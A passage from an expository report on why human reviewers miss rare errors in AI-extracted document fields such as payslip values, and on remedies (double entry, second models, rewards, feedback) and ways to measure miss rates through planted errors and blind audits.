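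Second readers can still be worthwhile. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that double reading found 148 cancers among 28,636 women, compared with 137 for single reading. This raised the share of cancers found (sensitivity) from 87.8 to 94.8 percent, with one more cancer found for roughly every 2,600 extra readings. The two readers disagreed about 5.6 percent of the mammograms, which then needed further discussion or a third opinion.

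Double reading may work better on clean documents than on mammograms. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched each display twice. When a display held two clearly visible Ts, they missed a T both times in 4.8 percent of cases, about what random lapses would produce. When one of the two Ts was faint, the figure was 17.8 percent. These experiments tested the same person twice rather than two people, but a second reviewer should likewise catch more of the first reviewer's misses on a clean payslip than on a smudged one.

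The rarity of errors could weaken the advantage of using two reviewers. Reviewers who work on similar documents learn that the same fields are nearly always right, and both may stop checking those fields. They would then miss the same errors, even on legible pages.

If a pair of reviewers misses 21 percent of errors rather than 9 percent, then in a set of 1,000 documents with 20 errors, the second reviewer adds fewer than two finds instead of four. The firm would pay for more than 500 extra reviews for each additional error found.

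If the second reviewer receives documents that the first has already corrected, the second would face a stronger low-prevalence effect than the first, because only six of the 20 errors remain and prevalence has dropped from 2 to 0.6 percent. It would be better to give both reviewers the software's original output and have a computer compare their decisions.

Reviewers could also give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Corbett and Munneke, in *It's not a tumor*, showed 18 students mammograms for half a second each and had them rate, from 0 to 100, whether to call the image back. When 5 percent of the images showed a tumour, averaging two students' ratings gave a sensitivity (d') about 13 percent higher than the students achieved individually. The average also beat the better student of each pair, but by reducing false alarms, not misses. A firm worried about misses would do better to act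 whenever either reviewer has a doubt.

Two reviewers can also divide the work by type of error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type than when one person looked for every type. One reviewer could, for example, check the amounts in every document while another checks the names and dates. Each field would still be checked only once, so the main extra work would be opening every document twice.

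### Typing the value again

In double entry, the reviewer types the net pay into an empty box beside the scan instead of judging whether the software's value is right. The task is the same whether the software is right or wrong, so the rarity of errors gives the reviewer no reason to demand more evidence or stop early. Carelessness is also easier to detect, because careless typing usually creates a mismatch that the computer reports, whereas approving a wrong value without looking leaves no record of the error.

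Barchard and colleagues found that double entry left far fewer errors than visual checking, but their students worked with data that people had typed. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with AI-extracted fields, so the benefit there is an inference.

Suppose the software gets 1 percent of fields wrong and the reviewer mistypes another 1 percent, which is about the error rate of the volunteers who typed in surveys for Korall and colleagues. In 1,000 fields, there would be about 20 mismatches, and the software would be wrong in half of them. Someone still has to judge which value is right in each case, but errors are no longer rare, and that person knows that at least one of the two values is wrong.

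The main drawback of double entry is the extra time it takes. If checking a field by eye takes three seconds and typing it takes six, double entry adds 50 minutes per 1,000 fields, plus five minutes to settle 20 mismatches at 15 seconds each. If a visual checker would have missed three of the ten software errors and double entry catches nearly all of them, each additional error caught takes about 18 minutes. That is worthwhile if a missed error wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example. However, retyping everything takes up much of the labour that the firm bought the software to save, so a firm might reserve double entry for fields such as account numbers, where an error does the most damage.

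Comparing a reviewer's typed entry with the software's would still miss some errors. If a smudge makes a 1 look like a 7, both may enter a 7. Both may also take the net total for the gross amount when the label is ambiguous, or accurately copy a figure from a forged payslip. Reviewers who can see the software's value may copy it, so the screen has to hide it until they finish typing. The system also has to standardise dates and addresses before it compares them, or it will report a mismatch whenever one version has "St." and the other "Street".

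### A second extraction model

A second model could replace the typist, and people would then check only the fields where the two models disagree. Jin and colleagues' work at OCBC gives this some support, since agreement with a second model was one of the outside checks that improved their system.

This method fails when both models give the same wrong value. The share of the first model's errors that the second repeats exactly has the same effect for the firm as a reviewer's miss rate. If each model gets ten fields in 1,000 wrong and that share is 30 percent, three errors pass unnoticed. The models would disagree on about 14 fields, and the first model would be wrong in half of these, so the person settling the disagreements would see errors often.

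Evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. When Jansen and colleagues tested eight language models on psychology studies in 2025, accuracy varied most between variables and least between models. The models apparently struggled with many of the same variables, which would make them wrong together more often than chance would predict. But two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so we can't estimate s from this result.

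The repeated date in the John Hancock test is a more hopeful case, because a second model with different training would probably have read nearly all of those cheques differently.

A firm could estimate s from a sample of documents whose correct values it already knows. It should repeat the estimate after each upgrade, because s may rise as models improve. The remaining errors are likely to come from documents that are hard for any model to read, and often for people too.

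### Pointing to the most suspicious item

A change of instructions removed the low-prevalence effect in laboratory experiments. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even when the target was absent. The same kinds of display produced a strong effect under ordinary instructions, but the researchers could not detect it with this "similarity search" in any of three experiments, each with 40 to 44 people. This is probably because people who must always choose an item cannot end the search by answering "absent".

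It is hard to know how to act on the choice, because most displays contain no target and so most choices are wrong. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that an airport that treated every choice as a threat would have very long queues.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step to similarity search. People clicked on the most T-like shape in a display, then said whether it was really a T. When Ts were rare, people were less likely to accept a true T as one. In another experiment, people watched road videos, clicked on the most hazardous place and said whether a driver would need to respond. They located the hazards whether they were rare or common, but their yes-or-no answers still showed the low-prevalence effect. Similarity search thus seems to help people find a target without making them more likely to report it.

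Document reviewers could similarly have to name the field they are least sure of on every form, though nobody seems to have tested this. Errors would then be more common in the second step. If 1 percent of payslip fields were wrong and a reviewer always named the wrong field when there was one, about 5 percent of the fields passed on would be wrong.

In the second step, the firm could also have someone retype the named field rather than make a yes-or-no decision. For 1,000 payslips, that would mean typing 1,000 values instead of 5,000.

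The weak point is how the reviewer chooses a field. A T is recognizable on sight, but a wrong net pay figure looks the same as a right one until somebody compares it with the scan. A reviewer in a hurry could name a field without opening the document, perhaps always choosing the faintest or the largest number. Lijo's AI reviewer faced a similar choice when limited to a single lookup, and caught only about a third of the errors. People who had to compare every field before choosing might do much better, but the firm would need a way to make sure they made the comparisons.

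### Rewards for finding rare errors

Paying people to find rare targets helps in some experiments. Navalpakkam and colleagues reported in 2009 that people missed fewer rare targets when they earned more for finding them, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two later studies with contradictory results.

Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent ran their experiments online, each with 36 people. Participants saw eight household objects at a time and looked for any of three targets. Half the displays contained a target. The most common target appeared in 70 percent of those displays and the rarest in 10 percent. Participants earned points towards a lottery only if they answered correctly within a second.

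In one experiment, every target was worth two points, and the odds of missing the rarest target (misses divided by hits) were about seven times the odds of missing the most common one. In another, the rarest target was worth seven points and the most common only one, and the ratio dropped to about four. The higher reward therefore did not fully offset the effect of the rarest target appearing one-seventh as often as the most common one.

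The comparison is not very firm, because different people took part in the two experiments and the researchers decided only afterwards to compare them. The difference was also clearer in response times than in misses. Hadjipanayi and colleagues did not test whether the unequal rewards raised false alarms, because their accuracy analysis covered only displays that contained a target.

A bank could give more credit for finding a wrong account number than a misspelt street. But it can reward reviewers fairly only where it knows the right answer, which in practice means planted errors or documents someone else has checked. If it paid for every challenge, reviewers would have a reason to challenge correct values. The one-second limit in the experiments made people less accurate overall, so a bonus for finding errors could do little good if the reviewer also had to meet a strict hourly quota.

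### Telling reviewers that they miss too much

Ordinary feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which can make people less likely to report a target. Feedback about misses can have the opposite effect. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues gave searchers mostly accurate feedback, but falsely told them they had missed a target on 20 percent of the displays without one. Peltier and Becker report that the searchers then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms. The searchers also won and lost points for their answers, so the feedback may not have been the only cause.

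Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested feedback without points. In their first experiment, 60 people without medical training each searched 500 mammograms, 4 percent of which contained a tumour added by the researchers. After each block, the researchers told some people that most people miss 20 percent of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40 percent. They told others that they were missing about 16 percent, and told a control group nothing. These miss rates were all invented. The researchers then tested other messages, again with 20 people in each group and targets in 4 percent of images.

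| What the researchers did | Images | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told people they missed more cancers than most | Mammograms | Fell | Rose |
| Told people they missed fewer cancers than most | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Told people they made too many misses and too many false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | Rose |
| Had people sign a pledge to search carefully | Letters | Fell | No reliable change |
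| Had people sign the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Stressed the medical importance of the search | Mammograms | Fell | No reliable change |

People told they were missing too many cancers took longer before answering "absent" and became more willing to report a cancer, but their sensitivity did not change. They also rated their own effort lower than the other groups rated theirs, which suggests that reviewers' sense of their own effort is a poor guide to how much they miss.

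People who were warned about both missed cancers and false alarms raised more false alarms and found no more cancers. A quality report that criticises reviewers for every kind of mistake at once might likewise achieve little.

The pledge and the appeal to importance look more attractive because they reduced misses without a reliable rise in false alarms. Payslips are probably closer to the letters than to the mammograms in how little they motivate people, so a pledge might work for payslip review. However, the people who signed the pledge had also read a short statement about why rare targets matter, while the control group read nothing, so the statement rather than the pledge may have reduced the misses.

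The groups were small, each person saw only 20 targets, and a session was much shorter than a year of work in a review team. These experiments show that people can miss fewer rare targets, but they had no condition with common targets, so they don't show how much of the low-prevalence effect remained.

A firm can use this method without lying. If a second check shows that a reviewer misses 40 percent of errors, the firm can tell the reviewer that figure and describe how a wrong account number affected a customer.

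### Forcing a fuller search

Several remedies are meant to make people search longer or more completely before they answer, but they have mostly failed. Chen and Howe report that enforced delays prevent some hasty key presses in very simple searches but do not reduce misses in difficult ones. A delay before the "approve" button becomes active might therefore help a reviewer who quickly confirms clean fields. A key for correcting the last answer could help in the same way without slowing everyone down.

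The Michigan State researchers describe other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. In one, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. They did not search more thoroughly, and the effect was as large as before. In another, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe split each display so that people saw half the items first and the rest a second later. This did not help, whether the two halves occupied separate areas or were mixed together. These results give little reason to expect much from marking unread parts of a page or spreading a form over two screens.

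The third attempt was to film people as they searched. This improved detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, so people must have found more of the common targets as well as the rare ones. Such a remedy could still be useful to a firm because it reduces the number of errors reviewers miss, even if they still miss rare errors at a higher rate than common ones. But constant filming is intrusive, and people may get used to it.

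Highlighting where to look has shown more promise. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman found that people made fewer errors when the program highlighted the position of every item in a noisy display, without indicating which one was the target. Review software could similarly highlight where on the scan it found each value. Reviewers would then spend less time searching and be less likely to overlook a field. But the highlight could also mislead them. If the software mistook the net total for the gross amount, it would highlight the net total, and the reviewer would see two matching numbers. To reveal the error, the highlight would need to include the printed label, and the reviewer would need to read it.

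### Breaks and rotation

Breaks relieve fatigue but don't change how rare extraction errors are, so whether they reduce misses depends on how many misses fatigue causes.

Some evidence suggests that sustained attention matters in searches for rare targets. Peltier and Becker had students watch a stream of letters for 15 minutes, looking for an A followed by an X. Students whose performance held up better over the test were also better at finding rare targets, but the correlation was only 0.29, which corresponds to about 8 percent of the variance. The search task was short, so fatigue could matter more over a full working day.

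However, Kunar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taylor-Phillips and others which suggests that the decline over time seen in laboratories may not occur when clinicians read real mammograms. Kunar's team thinks the importance of the work may keep these readers alert. Checking payslips is less likely to have that effect, so office reviewers may still need breaks. None of this evidence shows how long a reviewer should work before resting.

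Rotation has the same limit if reviewers move from one set of nearly perfect documents to another. It might help more if the other work contains many errors. An hour on badly scanned handwritten forms could make reviewers readier to report rare errors, as the bursts of common targets did for rare targets, without planted errors. No experiment seems to have tested this, and the benefit might not carry over if reviewers learn to expect errors only in handwriting.

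## Measuring misses in a working review team

A firm that tries one of these remedies needs to know whether its reviewers then miss fewer errors. The number of corrections they make is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

### Why corrections are not enough

Suppose reviewers correct 140 errors in 20,000 fields. If they caught every error, the software got 0.7 percent of fields wrong. If they missed half, it got 1.4 percent wrong. The log of corrections would be the same in both cases.

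Changes in the number of corrections over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose corrections fall from 280 to 140 after an upgrade. The upgrade may have cut errors from 400 to 200 while reviewers kept missing 30 percent of them. Or it may have cut errors only to 280 while the miss rate rose to 50 percent, as would be expected from a low-prevalence effect.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this point. They consider a filter that picks documents for people to read, as in a legal search, where nobody sees the relevant documents the filter leaves out. Two collections could have identical picked documents even if the filter left out nothing relevant in one and only relevant documents in the other. Someone who examines only the picked documents can't tell the two collections apart, so they can't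 rule out the worst case.

The same reasoning applies to review, where corrected fields correspond to the picked documents and approved fields to the ones left out. To estimate its reviewers' miss rate, a firm must either recheck some approved fields or plant a known number of errors.

### Planted errors as a measure

A firm can measure its reviewers' miss rate directly by planting known errors for them to find. If it plants 100 errors and reviewers miss 20, the miss rate for planted errors is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 29 percent. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors the software makes.

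Lijo acknowledges this problem and cites *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which tested five AI models as code reviewers on 100 planted bugs and 50 real changes in which programmers had fixed a bug. The best model had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. However, the planted bugs were in very short changes, with a median of 5 lines against 117 for the real ones. Almost all the real changes were longer than the longest planted one, so the study can't separate the effect of planting from the effect of length.

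*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a fairer comparison by having twelve AI reviewers judge real and planted bugs in the same 42 designs, written in code that describes computer hardware. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 percent). They rejected correct code about equally often in both sets, so planted bugs do not seem to have made them more suspicious. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs were harder to catch because they were in AI-written code that was meant to look right, while a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol. The size of the difference is uncertain, because every model judged the same 42 real bugs and three very hard ones could account for all 28 misses.

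Automatic checks on software that answers questions from a database showed a similar gap. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks using an AI judge held back 70 to 90 percent of planted errors, but the scoring system held back only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the software actually gave. The figures for planted errors overstate how well the checks catch errors, because the system already held back at least a third of the same answers before anyone planted errors in them.

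The evidence on people is weaker. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 airport screeners rated 34 percent of images with projected fake threats as unrealistic. Screeners complained, for example, of guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one. Staff at that airport detected 88 percent of the fake threats. The researchers think staff would probably detect a smaller share of real threats, but did not measure this. They also cite evidence that screeners who do better on fake threats do better in a certification test, so planted targets may still be useful for comparing people.

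Planted extraction errors could be unrealistic in the same way. A program that changes digits at random might produce a net pay larger than the gross pay, which a reviewer could notice without opening the scan. A firm that planted only one type of error could also get a misleading miss rate, because some types are easier to catch than others. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89 percent of planted figures that belonged to another company, which left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other types.

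The firm should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer restores the right value. The weakest model in Mahmud's study labelled 74 percent of the faulty designs as buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent. The firm also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who challenges nearly everything will catch most planted errors but be of little use.

### Auditing approved fields

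A blind audit can measure how many of the software's own errors reviewers miss. The firm draws a random sample of approved fields, and an auditor who can't see the reviewer's decision checks them against the documents.

In the example above, reviewers corrected 140 of 20,000 fields and approved 19,860. Suppose auditors check 2,000 of the approved fields and find 6 errors, or 0.3 percent. The calculation is then:

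- Errors left in the approved fields: 0.003 × 19,860, or about 60.
- Errors in the software's original output: 140 + 60 = 200.
- Miss rate: 60 / 200 = 30 percent.

The count of six could easily have been three or ten by chance. A standard exact method gives a 95 percent interval of 0.11 to 0.65 percent for the error rate among approved fields. That means 22 to 130 remaining errors and a miss rate of roughly 14 to 48 percent. Lawyers face the same problem when they estimate what share of the relevant documents a search has found. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several ways of calculating the interval. Exact methods often give slightly wider intervals than necessary.

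The table shows how the interval narrows with a larger sample if auditors keep finding errors in 0.3 percent of the fields.

| Approved fields audited | Errors found | Estimated miss rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 30% | 8–55% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 30% | 14–48% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 30% | 18–43% |
| 8,000 | 24 | 30% | 21–39% |

These intervals do not account for the limited number of approved fields. Accounting for it changes the interval only slightly for a sample of 2,000 (15 to 47 percent) but more for larger samples.

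Each doubling of the sample narrows the interval by a little over a quarter. If an auditor takes six seconds per field, 2,000 fields take over three hours and 8,000 take more than 13, plus the time to open the documents. Even if auditors found no errors in 2,000 fields, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 percent. An audit of this size can reveal a serious problem, but it probably couldn't show that the miss rate had risen from 20 to 30 percent after an upgrade.

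The calculation also assumes that auditors find every error in their sample, although they encounter errors even less often than the reviewers do. If the auditors missed 30 percent of them, about 85 errors would remain instead of 60, and the reviewers' miss rate would be 38 percent. Auditors should therefore use double entry instead of checking by eye.

Mistaken audit findings inflate the estimated miss rate. If two of the six apparent errors were really correct values, the estimate would drop to 22 percent. Mahmud found six "buggy" designs that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, and these accounted for half of the apparent misses. A third person should settle every disagreement before the firm counts it, and should also check that the reviewers' 140 corrections were right.

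Auditors need the source documents. In *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, Yamada, Chiu and colleagues (2024) had separate people check data from a clinical trial in parallel. Of 973 critical values, 53 were wrong, but a data manager without access to the source documents could have detected only 19. Yamada and colleagues counted the errors each method could in theory reveal, so the study doesn't show how many a person would have noticed.

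A firm can use an audit to check whether its planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers miss 10 percent of planted errors but the audit puts their overall miss rate at 30 percent, the planted errors are probably too easy. The firm could make them harder, or use them only to compare reviewers and track changes from month to month.

### Testing for the low-prevalence effect

To test whether reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, a firm has to change the error rate and keep everything else the same. A high miss rate could have other causes.

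A firm can measure the low-prevalence effect in its own review team by randomly splitting similar documents into two queues and planting the same set of test errors in both, in perhaps 0.5 percent of fields. It then plants enough extra errors in one queue to raise that queue's total error rate to about 10 percent. The firm compares how often reviewers miss the test errors in each queue, leaving out the extra errors. Using the same test errors in both queues prevents the choice of errors from affecting the comparison, a problem that weakened Ahr's proofreading experiment.

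Each reviewer should work on both queues, one after the other, with half the reviewers starting on each, and should never see the same document twice. Reviewers should get the same information about the software in both queues and no feedback on planted errors, since feedback could change their behavior in the next queue. The queues also need the same number of documents and the same breaks. Any hourly quota has to allow for the extra time that corrections take, or reviewers will be under more pressure in the error-rich queue.

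The firm should record false alarms, time per document and whether the reviewer opened the scan. It should compare times only on documents without errors, because correcting an error takes time. More misses and shorter times would suggest that reviewers stop checking sooner when errors are rare, while more misses and fewer false alarms would suggest that they need more evidence before flagging an error. Equal times would not rule out the effect, since the volunteers who rotated virtual cubes missed more rare targets without searching any faster.

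Such a test is feasible but large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 15 and 30 percent, the firm needs about 120 test errors in each queue. If 0.5 percent of fields contain test errors, each queue needs 24,000 fields, or 4,800 five-field payslips. At a minute per payslip, reviewing both queues would take 160 hours. The firm would need a larger sample if results varied greatly between reviewers, as they probably would.

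### When a firm can stop checking

Once software makes few enough errors, review may no longer be worth its cost. Showing that it has reached that point also requires an audit. If a share q of documents contains an error, the chance that k independently chosen documents are all clean is (1 − q)^k. A firm that wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below q needs this chance to be at most 5 percent, which gives

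k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q), or about 3/q when q is small.

It takes 299 clean audits to show that fewer than 1 percent of documents contain an error, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1 percent do. The audits have to check the software's original output, before any reviewer has corrected it. Ordinary approvals don't count as clean audits, because the reviewer may have missed something. If reviewers miss half the errors, about twice as many approvals in a row would be needed for the same assurance.

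Finding one error in the sample raises the required sample size from about 3/q to 4.7/q. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, checkers sample 300 of 70,000 items that a filter left out. If they find nothing relevant, at most 853 relevant items remain, at 97.5 percent confidence. If they find one, the limit rises to 1,287. The firm must also decide before it starts how large the audit will be and how many errors it will accept, because the stated confidence would be wrong if it kept extending the audit until the result looked good enough.

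Clustering raises the number further, because documents that tend to be right or wrong together provide less independent evidence. Lijo found no errors in 140 AI-drafted briefs, which would put the error rate below 2.1 percent if the briefs were independent. But they came from only 20 sets of company filings. If all the briefs from one set were always right or wrong together, the 140 briefs would provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and the limit would be 14 percent. The true limit is probably between the two.

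The same applies to fields within a document. A rough correction from survey statistics multiplies the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of fields checked per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With five fields and a correlation of 0.2, a firm would need about 540 clean fields instead of 299. It should also spread the sample over different senders and weeks, since one new payslip layout could cause a run of errors.

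### Audit schemes in use

*Quality control of phenotypic forms data* (Perdue, Albret and colleagues, 2010) describes a long-running scheme at the Type 1 Diabetes Genetics Consortium, which collected data from more than 200 clinics. Every quarter, staff at the coordinating centre typed in 5 percent of the forms again and compared the two versions. If more than 0.5 percent of the entries on any type of form were wrong, the regional office had to compare all forms of that type from that quarter with the paper originals. This happened only 27 times in the whole study, and the overall error rate was 0.1 percent. Early on, the coordinating centre discovered that one regional office's data did not match its forms, and the office had to enter everything again.

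That scheme controls the quality of the finished data, but it could easily fail to detect a high miss rate. In the example of 20,000 fields, reviewers missed 30 percent of the errors, leaving 60. A 5 percent sample would contain 1,000 fields and about three of those errors, and its error rate would exceed the 0.5 percent limit only about 8 percent of the time.

The US food-aid programme, SNAP, audits more deeply. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how states draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they can find income that was missing from the original documents. In the 2024 fiscal year, a payment counted as an error only if it was off by more than $56. A bank would also have to decide in advance what counts as an error, such as whether to include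 a misspelt street.

SNAP's audits measure wrong payments, not how many errors a reviewer would catch. Chohlas-Wood simulated an extra review before payment and had to assume the catch rates. The main simulation assumed that reviewers had a 50 percent chance of fixing the errors in any part of a case they checked, and an 80 percent chance of fixing a real error that AI had flagged. A review team could measure these rates by planting errors or running a blind audit.

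Auditing people does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008) followed one data manager who entered about 730,000 values from 6,446 Greek medical charts in four phases. After each phase, other people checked the work without the data manager's knowledge, and a colleague then went through the mistakes with the data manager. The share of mistakes did not change reliably from phase to phase, and Mauri and colleagues concluded that the checks were an avoidable cost. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one person with no control group. Even if the checks did not improve later work, they could still show how many errors remained.

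In the same study, random checks of 200 charts per phase found one wrong age in 800, while checks of implausible ages found 11 in 416. Entries near the end of the form, which had more than 110 positions, were also wrong more often than those near the start. A firm that wants to correct as many errors as possible should begin with suspicious values and the ends of long forms. But it can't estimate its miss rate from those checks alone, because they provide little information about how many errors remain among normal-looking values.
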